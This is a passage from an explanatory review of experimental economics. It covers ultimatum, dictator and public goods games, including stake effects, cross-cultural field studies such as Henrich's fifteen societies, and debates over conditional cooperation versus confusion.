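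The difference also seems to depend on the country. For the least developed country in the data, the estimates are 42.5% for proposers and 36.5% for dictators, and the gap could be due to chance. For the most developed country, they are 38.3% and 20.6%. People in poorer countries may share more out of fairness and less out of fear of rejection, or the difference between rich and poor countries may be largely a difference between students and other people. Students give unusually little as dictators, and experiments in poorer countries were more likely to take place outside laboratories, with people who weren't students. Controlling for laboratory experiments reduces the estimated effect of development on dictators' gifts but doesn't remove it. Grech and colleagues, whose model of dictator giving controlled for more features of the experiments, found almost no effect of living in a developing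 country.

### Would people refuse larger sums?

In many experiments the players divide about $10, so a responder who refuses a 20% offer loses only $2. She might give up that much to express her annoyance, but behave quite differently if the offer were worth a month's wages.

Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth (1998) tested this in Slovakia, where a research budget went further. They raised the amount to divide 25-fold, from about two and a half hours' wages to more than 60. Inexperienced proposers offered similar shares at all levels, but responders refused less often when more money was at stake. Lisa Cameron (1999) used even larger amounts in Indonesia, up to about three times what a participant typically spent in a month. Proposers did not offer smaller shares, and responders were more willing to accept a given share.

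Oosterbeek and colleagues found a similar pattern in their pooled results. They estimated that moving from the smallest amount to the largest, measured against average income in the country, reduced the share offered by less than 6 percentage points. Larger amounts also reduced refusals, but the effect was small compared with that of the share itself, which responders evidently cared about a great deal. Around the average, increasing the total by 48% had the same effect on refusals as increasing the responder's share by one percentage point. If the total were $100, the 48% increase would raise the value of a 40% offer by about $19, while the extra percentage point would raise it by $1.

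Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) tested much larger stakes in villages in northeast India, varying the total from 20 rupees to 20,000, or about 40 weeks' wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered smaller shares and responders refused less often. At the highest stakes almost nobody refused. The instructions encouraged low offers by pointing out that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount. The experimenters needed low offers to learn whether responders would accept them, but this instruction may also have made such offers seem more acceptable.

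The objection is therefore partly right, since refusals nearly disappear when they cost enough. But if responders cared only about maximising their money, they would never refuse a positive offer, whatever the total. These responders behaved as we would expect of people who dislike unfair treatment but also want money. Refusing 20% of $10 costs $2, while refusing 20% of 40 weeks' wages costs eight weeks' wages, and a person may reasonably accept only the smaller loss. The results show limits to how strongly people hold to fairness, but they don't show that refusals at ordinary stakes are mistakes, and many everyday norms of sharing concern small amounts.

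### Do players learn to accept?

Perhaps people refuse low offers because the game is unfamiliar, and would play as the theory predicts with more practice. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton made an early version of this argument in 1985, replying to Güth and colleagues. In their game the players had 100 pence to divide, and a responder who refused the first offer could then propose how to divide a smaller sum of 25 pence. A money-maximising responder could expect to keep nearly all of the 25 pence, so the first proposer should offer her about that much. At first the most common offer was half. When students who had been responders became proposers, the most common offer fell to about 25 pence.

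Experience in the other role may have taught them to think ahead. But the instructions had asked them to maximise their winnings, so some may have been doing what the experimenters wanted. Their experience changed what they offered, but this doesn't show whether practice would change what responders refuse.

In the pooled data, proposers offered about 3 percentage points more when they had not played before, but the difference was only marginally significant. Experience had no clear effect on refusals. John List and Todd Cherry (2000) tested responders more directly with an experiment designed to produce many low offers. They found some evidence that responders learned to accept them.

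However, John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed in *Learning to Be Imperfect* (1995) that learning need not lead to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. They used a simplified game with four units to divide, in which the proposer can offer two units, which responders always accept, or one, which they may refuse. If a fraction *q* of responders would refuse the low offer, it earns the proposer 3(1 − *q*) on average, compared with 2 from an equal split. The low offer therefore earns the proposer less whenever *q* is above one-third.

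Suppose people gradually copy whatever has earned others more, and half of responders start out willing to refuse low offers. Low offers earn proposers 1.5 units on average, half a unit less than equal splits, so proposers soon give them up. Responders who are willing to refuse also earn less than those who accept everything, but only when they receive a low offer. When only 1% of proposers make low offers, a responder who is willing to refuse them loses an average of 0.01 units per round. A proposer who makes low offers still loses 0.5 units per round, fifty times as much. Low offers can therefore almost disappear before responders learn to accept them, and after that responders have very little reason to start accepting them.

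The population has then settled on a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect. Whether it stays there depends on mistakes. If proposers occasionally make low offers by accident, responders who refuse them lose a little, so willingness to refuse slowly declines. But responders also make mistakes, which can bring new refusers into the population. Gale and colleagues found that generous offers can persist if responders' behaviour is sufficiently more erratic than proposers'. They considered this difference plausible because responders lose less from their mistakes.

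The model shows how a norm of fair offers could last among people who care only about their own money. It also explains why a few rounds of practice may change proposers more than responders. But the norm lasts only if enough responders are willing to refuse at the outset, and the model doesn't explain why they would be. People may bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where they deal with the same people repeatedly and a reputation for accepting anything would hurt them.

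### The same offer with different alternatives

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) tested whether responders' refusals depend on what else the proposer could have offered. They should not if responders refuse out of habit whenever their share is too small. Proposers divided 10 points by choosing between two options. One was always to keep 8 points and offer 2, and the experimenters varied the other. In one version the two options were identical, so the proposer had no real choice. Responders stated in advance whether they would accept each possible offer.

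| Other option (proposer's points / responder's points) | Responders who refused 8/2 | Proposer's average earnings from 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 2/8 | 27% | 5.9 |
| 8/2 (no choice) | 18% | 6.6 |
| 10/0 | 9% | 7.3 |

Responders refused an offer of 2 points out of 10 about five times as often when the proposer's only alternative was an equal split as when his only alternative was to keep everything. The offer looked greedy when he had passed up an equal split, which was an obvious fair alternative, and kind when he could have offered nothing. When his only alternative was to keep 2 points and give away 8, the offer was easier to excuse, and fewer responders refused it than when he could have split the points equally.

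Even when the proposer had no choice, 18% of responders refused, so some apparently objected to the unequal split itself and not just to the proposer's intentions. Sally Blount (1995) had also found that responders would accept less from a random device than from a person who stood to gain from the offer.

Proposers seem to have anticipated these reactions. When the alternative was an equal split, offering 2 points earned them 4.4 on average, less than the 5 they would get from an accepted equal split, and only 31% made the low offer. When the alternative was to give away 8 points, the low offer earned much more than the alternative, and 73% chose it. When the alternative was to keep everything, all of them made the low offer. Most proposers chose the option that earned more, though fairness may also have influenced their choices.

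A responder who cares only about the final split, however much she dislikes inequality, should treat an 8/2 offer the same way in all four versions. The differences suggest that responders compare an offer with what the proposer ought to have done given his options. Dictators were also sensitive to the available options when experimenters let them take money as well as give it. A theory that explains refusals through responders' preferences therefore has to include more than the final amounts.

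## Fifteen small-scale societies play the same games

Most players in the experiments described so far were university students, who behave in much the same way in many countries. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm, hunt and fish in the Peruvian Amazon. Their offers were unusually low, yet responders accepted almost all of them. Henrich and other researchers then ran the games in 15 small-scale societies to find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception.

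### The Machiguenga result

Machiguenga families produce nearly everything they need and seldom cooperate with people outside the family. In *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior*, Henrich (2000) describes how 21 pairs from one village each divided 20 soles, a little over two days' pay. Proposers offered 26% on average, and the most common offer was 15%. Responders refused just one offer, although ten of the 21 were below 20%.

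Henrich had explained the game in person to people who knew him, so he repeated it in Los Angeles to see whether his procedure had caused the result. He used the same instructions and set the stakes at about the same number of days' pay. He recruited graduate students from a single department with about as many members as the village had adults. These students offered 48% on average.

After the game, several Machiguenga responders told him they would accept any amount. They seemed to think it was bad luck to be a responder, and did not blame the proposer. The few proposers who offered half called this fair, but were sure others in the village would have accepted less. These proposers had all dealt with Westerners, especially missionaries, more than their neighbours had. In Los Angeles, some proposers offered half because they feared a responder might refuse a lower offer.

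### Offers and refusals in 15 societies

*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results of the larger project. Twelve field researchers worked in 12 countries. Of the 15 societies, three lived mainly by foraging, six by slash-and-burn gardening, four by nomadic herding and two by small-scale farming. All 15 played the ultimatum game, with 564 pairs in total, and each pair divided at least a day's local wage. The researchers also ran six public goods games and three dictator games. Everyone played anonymously and only once.

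Seven of the societies illustrate how much the results differed:

| Society | Country | Pairs | Average offer | Offers refused | Refusals of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia | 19 | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) | 3 of 8 (invented offers) |
| Aché | Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
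| Tsimane | Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga | Peru | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

In Lamalera, the researcher showed responders made-up offers, averaging 30%, to learn whether they would refuse low ones. Henrich and colleagues write that average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, but the averages in their table range from 25%, among the Quichua of Ecuador, to 57%.

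The money-maximising prediction failed for proposers in every society, because they did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount. Responders matched it in about half the societies, where they refused almost no offers. Some of these cases are weak evidence because responders received hardly any low offers, as among the Aché. The Tsimane, Quichua and Machiguenga provide stronger evidence, because their responders received many low offers and accepted nearly all of them.

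In *Overview and Synthesis*, a 2004 summary of the project, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues claimed that no society was "even roughly consistent" with pure self-interest. The 2005 article claims only that none was fully consistent with it, which better describes these responders.

### Generous proposers or cautious ones?

High offers may come from selfish proposers who fear refusal, so Henrich and colleagues estimated each society's income-maximising offer, the one that would have earned proposers the most given how often responders refused offers of each size.

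Tsimane proposers probably offered much more than they needed to. Their offers averaged 37%, and responders accepted all 70. If responders would always accept 20%, a proposer who offered that would keep 80% of the money instead of 63%.

However, only five of the 70 offers were at 20% or below. An offer of 20% earns less on average than a guaranteed 63% if responders refuse it more than about 21% of the time. Even at that refusal rate, there would be about a 30% chance that responders would accept all five. The evidence is stronger for slightly higher offers. Around 33 of the offers were at 30% or below. If responders refused a tenth of such offers, a proposer who offered 30% would earn 63% on average, but the chance of seeing no refusals at all would be only about 3%. A proposer who offered 30% would therefore very probably have earned more than 63% on average.

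The researchers could not calculate an exact income-maximising offer for the Tsimane, because the calculation requires some refusals. They could for eight other small-scale groups, and in six of these the average offer was clearly above the income-maximising one. In the other two, the Hadza and the farmers among the Sangu (another Tanzanian people), the average offer was close to it. Hadza proposers therefore do not seem to have misjudged their responders, even though the responders refused nearly a quarter of all offers.

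Henrich and colleagues calculate that proposers in the other six groups would have to be implausibly averse to risk for caution to explain their high offers. Even among the Shona of Zimbabwe, where the required aversion is smallest, a proposer would have to value a 50% chance of $9 at no more than 4 cents.

A more plausible explanation is that proposers did not know how often responders would refuse. In all six groups, the average offer was just above what a proposer who was very pessimistic about refusals would have chosen to maximise income. A selfish, pessimistic proposer might therefore have made the same offers.

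Dictators gave 31% of the stake among the Orma of Kenya, 20% among the Hadza and 32% among the Tsimane, although recipients could not refuse. In the ultimatum game, where they could, proposers offered 44%, 33% and 37%. On these figures, the threat of refusal adds 13 percentage points among the Orma and Hadza but only 5 among the Tsimane, where refusals are rare. Fear of refusal therefore doesn't explain most of what proposers offered in these three societies.

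The Achuar and Quichua of Ecuador live side by side and often intermarry. The researcher paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers from both faced the same chance of a refusal for any given offer. Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%. The two groups must have differed in what they wanted or in what they expected of the same responders.

### Everyday rules in an unfamiliar game

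Henrich and colleagues suggest that many players treated the game like a familiar situation from daily life. In Lamalera, whaling crews follow fixed rules to divide each catch among the hunters and many others, and 63% of proposers there offered exactly half. The Hadza share meat partly because they fear gossip and exclusion, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to bring meat home unseen. Their low offers and frequent refusals resemble this reluctant sharing. Among the Au and Gnau, a person who accepts a large gift owes the giver a favour and loses standing until he repays it. This may be why responders there refused offers above half about as often as offers below it.

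These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and might have found customs to match other results just as easily. The Aché case is especially uncertain. Aché hunters share their meat among all the households, and most Aché proposers offered 40% or 50%. But the researcher had explained the game by comparing it to the way the Aché divide the fat of the animals they hunt, so the comparison may have suggested those offers.

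The evidence is better for the Orma, who compared the public goods game to their *harambee* collections. They believe that richer households should give more to a *harambee*, and wealthier players contributed more in the game. But wealthier players did not offer more in the ultimatum game, which the Orma had not compared to *harambee*. If wealthier people were just more generous, they should have given more in both games. Only 24 people played the public goods game, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that the Orma applied the *harambee* rule specifically to the game they had compared to it.

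Contributions to public goods also varied widely between societies. The Machiguenga contributed 22% of their money on average, and none of them contributed everything. Students at the University of Michigan contributed 43% under the same rules, and the Aché contributed 65% in a slightly different version. In five of the six small-scale societies, at most 5% of players contributed nothing, whereas contributing nothing is often the most common choice among students.

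### Markets and cooperation

To explain the differences between societies, the researchers ranked them by how much making a living depended on cooperating with people outside the close family, a measure they called payoffs to cooperation. To produce such a ranking, the field researchers stood in a line and compared the societies they had studied with those of the people next to them, swapping places until nobody needed to move. They also ranked the societies by market exchange, settlement size and political complexity, and averaged these three ranks into a measure of market integration.

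Average offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure. As a percentage of the money, the estimated relationship is

average offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × payoffs to cooperation + 1.2 × market integration.

The Machiguenga score 1 for payoffs to cooperation and 4.5 for market integration, which predicts an average offer of 34%. The Lamalera whalers score 7 and 9, which predicts 52%. The actual averages were 26% and 57%, a wider gap than predicted. Across all the societies, the two measures account for 47% of the variation in average offers.

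These rankings depend on the researchers' judgement, and at least one of them changed. The 2004 summary gives the Shona a score of 5 for payoffs to cooperation, but the 2005 article gives them a 1. In the formula, that difference changes the average offer by about 8 percentage points. Henrich and colleagues checked whether ranking errors mattered by swapping societies that were adjacent in the ranking. Their results held, but this check does not cover an error of four places.

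Most of the variation in individual offers was between people in the same society, and differences between societies accounted for only about 12% of it. People who worked for wages offered more than their neighbours among the Orma, but not in six other societies. Among the Tsimane, offers differed between villages, but people who lived near the market town offered no more than those who lived far from it.

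We would expect this if each village has its own norm, which people follow whatever their personal experience of markets. But we would also expect it if markets have no effect and offers depend on something else that varies between communities, and fifteen averages are too few to rule that out.

### The second round

In 2010 Henrich and 13 co-authors published a second set of results in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. They tested 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of which were new to the project. They measured market integration by the share of calories each household bought, averaged over the community, instead of ranking societies as before. The averages ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra, Ghana, and in Missouri. Responders also stated in advance which offers they would accept, so the researchers could learn how they would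 respond to low offers even if no proposer made one.

Market integration still predicted higher offers after the researchers controlled for community size, income, education and other characteristics. Offers were 2 to 3.4 points higher for each 20-percentage-point increase in the share of calories that people bought. At that rate, people in a community that bought all its food would offer 10 to 17 points more than people in one that bought none. The earlier measure combined markets with settlement size, so it could not separate their effects. The new result makes it less likely that markets only seemed to matter because people with more access to them lived in larger settlements.

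The main regressions in the second round included religion instead of the measure of payoffs to cooperation, so the second round did not test the earlier finding about those payoffs in the same way. Christians and Muslims offered about 6 to 10 percentage points more than other people, although the researchers did not find this in every game. The evidence is also limited because every participant in eight of the populations was Christian or Muslim, and none of the Hadza participants were.

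The researchers also ran a third-party punishment game. In their example, one player divides $100 with another, and a third player, who has $50, can pay $10 to take $30 away from the first. A third player who cared only about money would never pay. A 2006 report by the team described how people in these populations punished, and the 2010 paper adds that people in larger communities punished more. Henrich and his co-authors had predicted this because a bad reputation deters people less where many people don't know each other, so norms there have to rely more on punishment.

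They use these results to argue against the rival view that people treat strangers fairly because they evolved to cooperate with relatives and neighbours, and mistakenly apply the same instincts in anonymous games. That view doesn't explain why people who depend more on markets make higher offers, whereas norms that developed along with markets could. However, the data don't show which came first. Markets may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, but may also grow more easily where people already do.

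### Dictator games among the Ik

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik of Uganda repaired their roofs at night to avoid owing favours, and concluded in 1972 that they had a culture of selfishness. In *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020) tested this conclusion with dictator games. They gave each of 120 adults 20 coins, together worth about a day's wage, to divide with an anonymous member of their community.

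The researchers divided the players into four groups of 30. The first group played the standard game and gave 23% on average. The second heard that the recipient was in need. Before playing, the third answered questions about earth spirits, which many Ik believe bring trouble to people who don't share. Only the fourth group, which both answered the questions about spirits and heard that the recipient was in need, gave significantly more than the first.

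Townsend and colleagues conclude that Ik culture encourages generosity. That may be true, but a question about spirits who punish selfish people also gives players a strong hint about what the researcher hopes to see. Their fieldwork supports the conclusion more directly. They saw Ik households share food, water, clothing and money throughout the year, and the Ik told them that sharing mattered most in the hungry season. They attribute the behaviour Turnbull saw to the severe famine of 1965 and 1966, when people were too exhausted to cooperate.

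The comparison with other societies is less convincing. In 17 earlier studies dictators gave 35% on average, and the researchers calculated that the average in a new study should fall between 19% and 52%. The Ik average of 23% is within this range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible result would be. An average of 23% is enough to reject the claim that the Ik are thoroughly selfish, but it doesn't show that they give as much as other people.

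The anthropologist Polly Wiessner found a similar contrast among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who gave relatively little in dictator games but shared routinely in daily life. She described the anonymous game as "a social and cultural vacuum". Townsend and colleagues add that people associate cash with trade, and food and housing with sharing. If so, a low gift of cash may be a poor predictor of how somebody would share a meal.

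Henrich and his co-authors see cash and anonymity as an advantage because they want to study the norms people apply to strangers in markets. But with this design, higher offers in market societies may mean only that people there have learned rules for dealing with strangers over money, and people elsewhere may be just as fair in the situations they know.

### Do the games measure the same thing everywhere?

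Researchers who rank societies by fairness have to assume that an offer measures the same trait everywhere. Jiménez-Buedo (2026) disputes this assumption in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*. She is responding to the philosopher Francesco Guala, who holds that the ultimatum game measures how sensitive people are to social norms and compared it to a thermometer that researchers can carry from place to place.

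Early thermometers were unreliable, but scientists used them to develop a clearer idea of temperature, and then used that idea to build better thermometers. Jiménez-Buedo argues that nothing similar has happened with the ultimatum and dictator games. Different researchers have treated the size of a gift as a measure of altruism, fairness or ethnic bias, often without defining the trait, and the results have no agreed meaning outside the experiment.

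Her main example is the Machiguenga. If the game measured sensitivity to norms, their low offers would mean that they were less sensitive than students in Los Angeles. She thinks this makes no sense, because the Machiguenga may have followed different norms, under which a low offer was not an insult. In her view, they played a different game from the students, even though they had the same instructions. Henrich learned how they understood the game through interviews and fieldwork, and could not have learned it from their offers alone.

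This objection is strong against calling one society fairer than another, but weaker against the finding about markets. If the offers had only a local meaning, it would be surprising for them to rise with market integration in two largely different sets of societies, especially since the researchers measured market integration differently each time. The offers are probably comparable across societies to some extent, even if they reflect how people handle anonymous cash dealings rather than how fair they are in general.

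Jiménez-Buedo accepts that the games are useful for exploring behaviour and testing hypotheses. Researchers can still ask, for example, whether the Ik give more when they hear that the recipient is in need. Even if her argument is right, the money-maximising prediction still fails, because showing this doesn't require a common scale. A Hadza responder who understands the rules and refuses a positive offer gives up money, whatever else the game means to her.

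In a commentary published with the 2005 article, Ken Binmore accepts the results but rejects Henrich and colleagues' conclusion about economic theory. Like Weibull, he points out that the theory does not assume selfishness. In his view, inexperienced players begin with whatever norm the game brings to mind, and that norm survives in daily life because it is an equilibrium among people who deal with each other repeatedly.

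Henrich and colleagues also believe that different societies have settled on different equilibria, but they think people come to value their society's norms for their own sake, and so follow them even with a stranger they will never meet again. Binmore expects people to adapt as they learn how the new game works. Both views predict that first-time players will behave differently in different societies, so one-shot games cannot distinguish between them. A better test is whether people who play repeatedly keep following the norm after they learn what it costs them.

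## Public goods games: contributions that start high and fall

Experimenters often have people play the public goods game repeatedly, typically for ten rounds. A player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, but people start by contributing about half of what they have. In most small groups contributions then fall, though they seldom reach zero.

### How much people contribute

*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) surveys the early experiments. In its simplest example, four students have $5 each and the marginal per capita return is 0.5. When people play such a game once, a group typically contributes $8 to $12 of its $20, or 40% to 60%. Some players contribute everything, some nothing, and others part of their money.

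Mark Isaac and colleagues (1984) ran ten rounds in groups of four and ten, and varied the marginal per capita return:

| Marginal per capita return | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 26% | 17% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 67% | 57% | 58% |

Money-maximising players would contribute nothing in either row. But a dollar contributed costs the giver 70 cents in the first row and only 25 cents in the second, and people evidently cared about the difference, because contributions fell only in the first. Other experiments in Ledyard's survey produced steeper declines, in one case from 68% to 8%, while repetition made no difference in groups of 40 and 100.

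In *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Zelmer (2003) pooled 27 studies with 711 groups. People contributed more when the marginal per capita return was higher, when they could communicate, when they stayed in the same group throughout and when the instructions described the choice in positive terms. Children contributed more than adults. People contributed less when they started with unequal sums, when they had taken part in such an experiment before, and when the experimenter first asked what they expected others to do. This last effect is a problem for researchers who study expectations, because asking about them may change behaviour.

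In an experiment by Robyn Dawes and colleagues (1977), 31% of people contributed without communication and 71% with it. This increase is hard to explain if people care only about money, because a promise that nobody can enforce doesn't change the payoffs.

### Learning to be selfish?

The decline is the best evidence for the money-maximising prediction. A player in the first round may not have worked out that contributing loses money. In that case the early contributions violate assumption (a), that players do the best they can given what others do, and are little evidence about assumption (b), that they care only about their own money. If contributions fall as people gain experience, the prediction may be right for people who understand the game. Binmore also expects this decline when people bring a norm from daily life into an unfamiliar setting.

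In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) tested this explanation against a second one, in which selfish players understand the game from the start but contribute for strategic reasons. David Kreps and colleagues (1982) had shown that cooperating early in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be an equilibrium if players are unsure whether the others are fully rational and selfish. A selfish player then contributes to keep the others contributing, and stops as the last round approaches.

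Andreoni put players in groups of five and gave each player 50 tokens per round, with a marginal per capita return of 0.5. Thirty "Partners" stayed in the same group for ten rounds. Forty "Strangers" changed groups at random after each round, so they had almost nothing to gain by encouraging others to contribute later. If early contributions were strategic, Partners should have contributed more than Strangers.

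| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners: average contribution (tokens) | 24.1 | 18.4 | 5.8 |
| Strangers: average contribution (tokens) | 25.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 |
| Partners who contributed nothing | 17% | 33% | 70% |
| Strangers who contributed nothing | 15% | 15% | 43% |

Partners contributed less than Strangers in every round. In the last round nobody had a strategic reason to contribute, yet Strangers gave more than twice as much as Partners. Both groups had also had ten rounds to learn.

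The strongest evidence against the learning explanation came after round 10, when Andreoni surprised some of the players by telling them they would play another ten rounds. He stopped after three because his budget ran out. People who had learned that contributing loses money would not have forgotten it because of an announcement, yet Partners went back to contributing within an average of 0.2 tokens of what they had in round 1. Strangers increased their contributions from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 two rounds later.

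Only 15 Partners took part in the restart, but *Partners and Strangers Revisited* (Croson, 1996) repeated the experiment and also found that the restart affected Partners more than Strangers. *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation* (Fehr and Schurtenberger, 2018) describes a similar pattern when people play several repeated games, each with a new group. Contributions start high in each game and are very low by its end.

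Croson's other main result was that Partners contributed more than Strangers, which Andreoni had not found. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) lists 13 such comparisons. Partners contributed more in five, Strangers contributed more in four, and four found no difference. Zelmer's pooled results also show higher contributions in stable groups, so strategy probably explains some of the contributions. It could also explain the restart effect among Partners, because a selfish player with ten new rounds ahead has a new reason to encourage cooperation. The restart effect is therefore evidence against simple learning, but not against every equilibrium explanation.

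Strategy cannot explain why people contribute in a game they play only once, or in the last round. Nine of Andreoni's 30 Partners still contributed in round 10, giving 19 tokens on average. Five of the nine had contributed nothing in some earlier round, so they had at least tried the selfish choice.

### Conditional cooperation

Many people contribute more if they expect others to contribute more. This is hard to establish in an ordinary public goods game, because the experimenter sees what people contribute but not what they expect. Asking them helps only partly, because people may form their expectations to fit their choices. Dawes and colleagues suspected this when they found that people who cooperated also expected more cooperation.

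Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) got round the problem with a version of the strategy method, in which players decide in advance what they would do in each possible situation. The game was the one with four players, 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.4, and it went as follows:

1. Each player decides how much to contribute without knowing what the others will do.
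2. She then fills in a table with 21 rows. In each row she enters what she would contribute if the other three contributed 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens on average.
3. The experimenter picks one member of the group at random. For that player the table counts, in the row that matches what the other three decided in step 1. For the other three, the decision in step 1 counts.

Either decision may determine a player's earnings, so she has a reason to take both seriously. Someone who cares only about money would enter zero in every row, as about a third of the subjects did. Half were conditional cooperators, who entered larger contributions in rows where the others contributed more.

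Most conditional cooperators fall slightly short of the others' average, and Fehr and Schurtenberger show why this is enough to produce a decline. In their model a player earns *x* tokens and feels uncomfortable if her contribution *c* is below the norm *n*, which here is the average contribution of the others. Her utility is

*u* = *x* − *γ*(*n* − *c*)² if *c* is below *n*, and *u* = *x* otherwise,

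where *γ* is how much she cares about the norm. Take a player with a *γ* of 0.3. By contributing one token less than the others she saves 0.6 tokens and suffers discomfort worth 0.3, so she gains. If she withholds a second token, she saves 1.2 in total but the discomfort also rises to 1.2. She therefore contributes exactly one token less than she expects from the others. A player with a *γ* above 0.6 matches them exactly.

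Now suppose that people expect the others to contribute what they contributed in the previous round, and that everyone except a free rider starts at 10 tokens. The average contribution in the group is then:

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players who contribute one token less than they expect | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Three who match exactly and one free rider | 7.5 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

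People in both groups only revise their expectations of each other. Nobody becomes more selfish or learns anything new about the payoffs. In the second group, one free rider is enough to lower the contributions of three people who would otherwise have kept contributing 10 tokens indefinitely.

If all four players in the example match exactly, any equal contribution is an equilibrium, including 20 tokens each. If all four fall one token short, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, which is also the equilibrium for players who maximise their own money. We therefore can't tell from a decline towards zero alone whether people care only about money.

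Conditional cooperators may also respond to a restart. If they treat it as a new beginning and expect the others to do the same, it makes sense for them to make high contributions again. Andreoni similarly suggested that people may follow a rule of thumb for the start of a repeated dilemma.

### Confusion

Perhaps many of the people who seem to be cooperating have misunderstood the game. Because the predicted contribution is zero and nobody can contribute less, mistakes can only raise contributions. Someone who picked a number of tokens from 0 to 20 at random would contribute 10 on average and appear partly cooperative.

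Economists model such mistakes with quantal response equilibrium, in which players respond imperfectly to each other's behaviour and make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025) give the usual formula in *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power *βu*, where *u* is the action's utility and *β* measures how rational the player is. When *β* is zero, the player chooses at random. As *β* increases, the player becomes more likely to choose the best action.

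In the game with 20 tokens, suppose that players care only about money and that utility is measured in tokens. The formula then gives these average contributions:

| *β* | Marginal per capita return of 0.4 | Marginal per capita return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 29% |

If *β* rises as people gain experience, contributions start near half the endowment and decline, and they stay higher when contributing costs less. Selfish people who make mistakes could therefore produce the main patterns in the data without following any norm.

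One way to test this is to change the payoffs so that people can also err by contributing too little. In an experiment Andreoni published in 1993, each player had 7 tokens. The equilibrium was to contribute 3, and the group would have earned the most if everyone had contributed 6. If people wanted to help the group, they should have contributed more than 3, but they contributed 2.84 on average.

Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Hideki Yamaguchi (1992) used two marginal per capita returns, 0.7 and about 1.4. At the higher return, contributing everything maximizes both a player's own earnings and the group's. They also gave some players only a rough table of payoffs and others a detailed one.

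| Marginal per capita return | Average contribution with the rough table | Average contribution with the detailed table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% | 18% |
| 1.4 | 50% | 72% |

With the rough table, players kept half their money even when keeping it helped nobody. Spite could explain this, but Ledyard thinks mistakes are more likely. The results with the detailed table support him, because better information moved contributions towards the equilibrium in both games. He guesses that about half of subjects try to maximise their money but make a few mistakes, and that another 40% respond to incentives but also to fairness, altruism or the effort of thinking. The remaining 10% behave in ways he can't explain.

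However, random mistakes can't explain conditional cooperation. A contributed token costs 0.6 tokens whatever the others contribute, so a money-maximiser who makes random mistakes would enter about the same average contribution in every row of the strategy-method table. Only a more specific mistake could explain why people match others.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West looked for such a mistake in 2016 by having people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. A player who matches others out of fairness or kindness has no reason to match a computer. According to the University of Oxford's account, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), people behaved the same way with computers as with other people. Many apparent conditional cooperators seemed to think that contributing would earn them money.

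Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, extended the argument to repeated games. They proposed that players start out uncertain or mistaken and then learn from their own earnings. Across 237 public goods games, they found that this learning explained how fast contributions fell better than altruistic explanations did.

### How much can confusion explain?

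In 1995 Andreoni tried to measure confusion directly. One group of players was paid in the usual way, and another was paid according to how they ranked against each other. In the ranked version, a player who contributes helps the others overtake her and the group as a whole can't gain, so anyone who still contributes has presumably misunderstood. Andreoni and Croson report that confusion accounted for at least a third of cooperation in the experiment, and a taste for cooperation for at least 43%. Many players also seemed to understand the incentives long before they stopped contributing. They first tried to get others to cooperate and gave up only when this failed.

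The restart is a second problem for the confusion account. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, regard it as inconsistent with pure learning. A player who has learned from her earnings that contributing loses money should not need to learn it again in round 11.

Fehr and Schurtenberger cite two further kinds of evidence that confusion alone does not explain contributions. When experimenters put cooperative people in the same group, contributions can stay very high, whereas people who were merely confused should learn to contribute less whoever they play with. Behaviour in the games also predicts behaviour outside them, which would be strange if contributors had simply misread the instructions. Fishermen who contribute more in a public goods game use equipment with larger holes, which lets young shrimps escape, and Ethiopian communities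 with more conditional cooperators manage their shared resources better.

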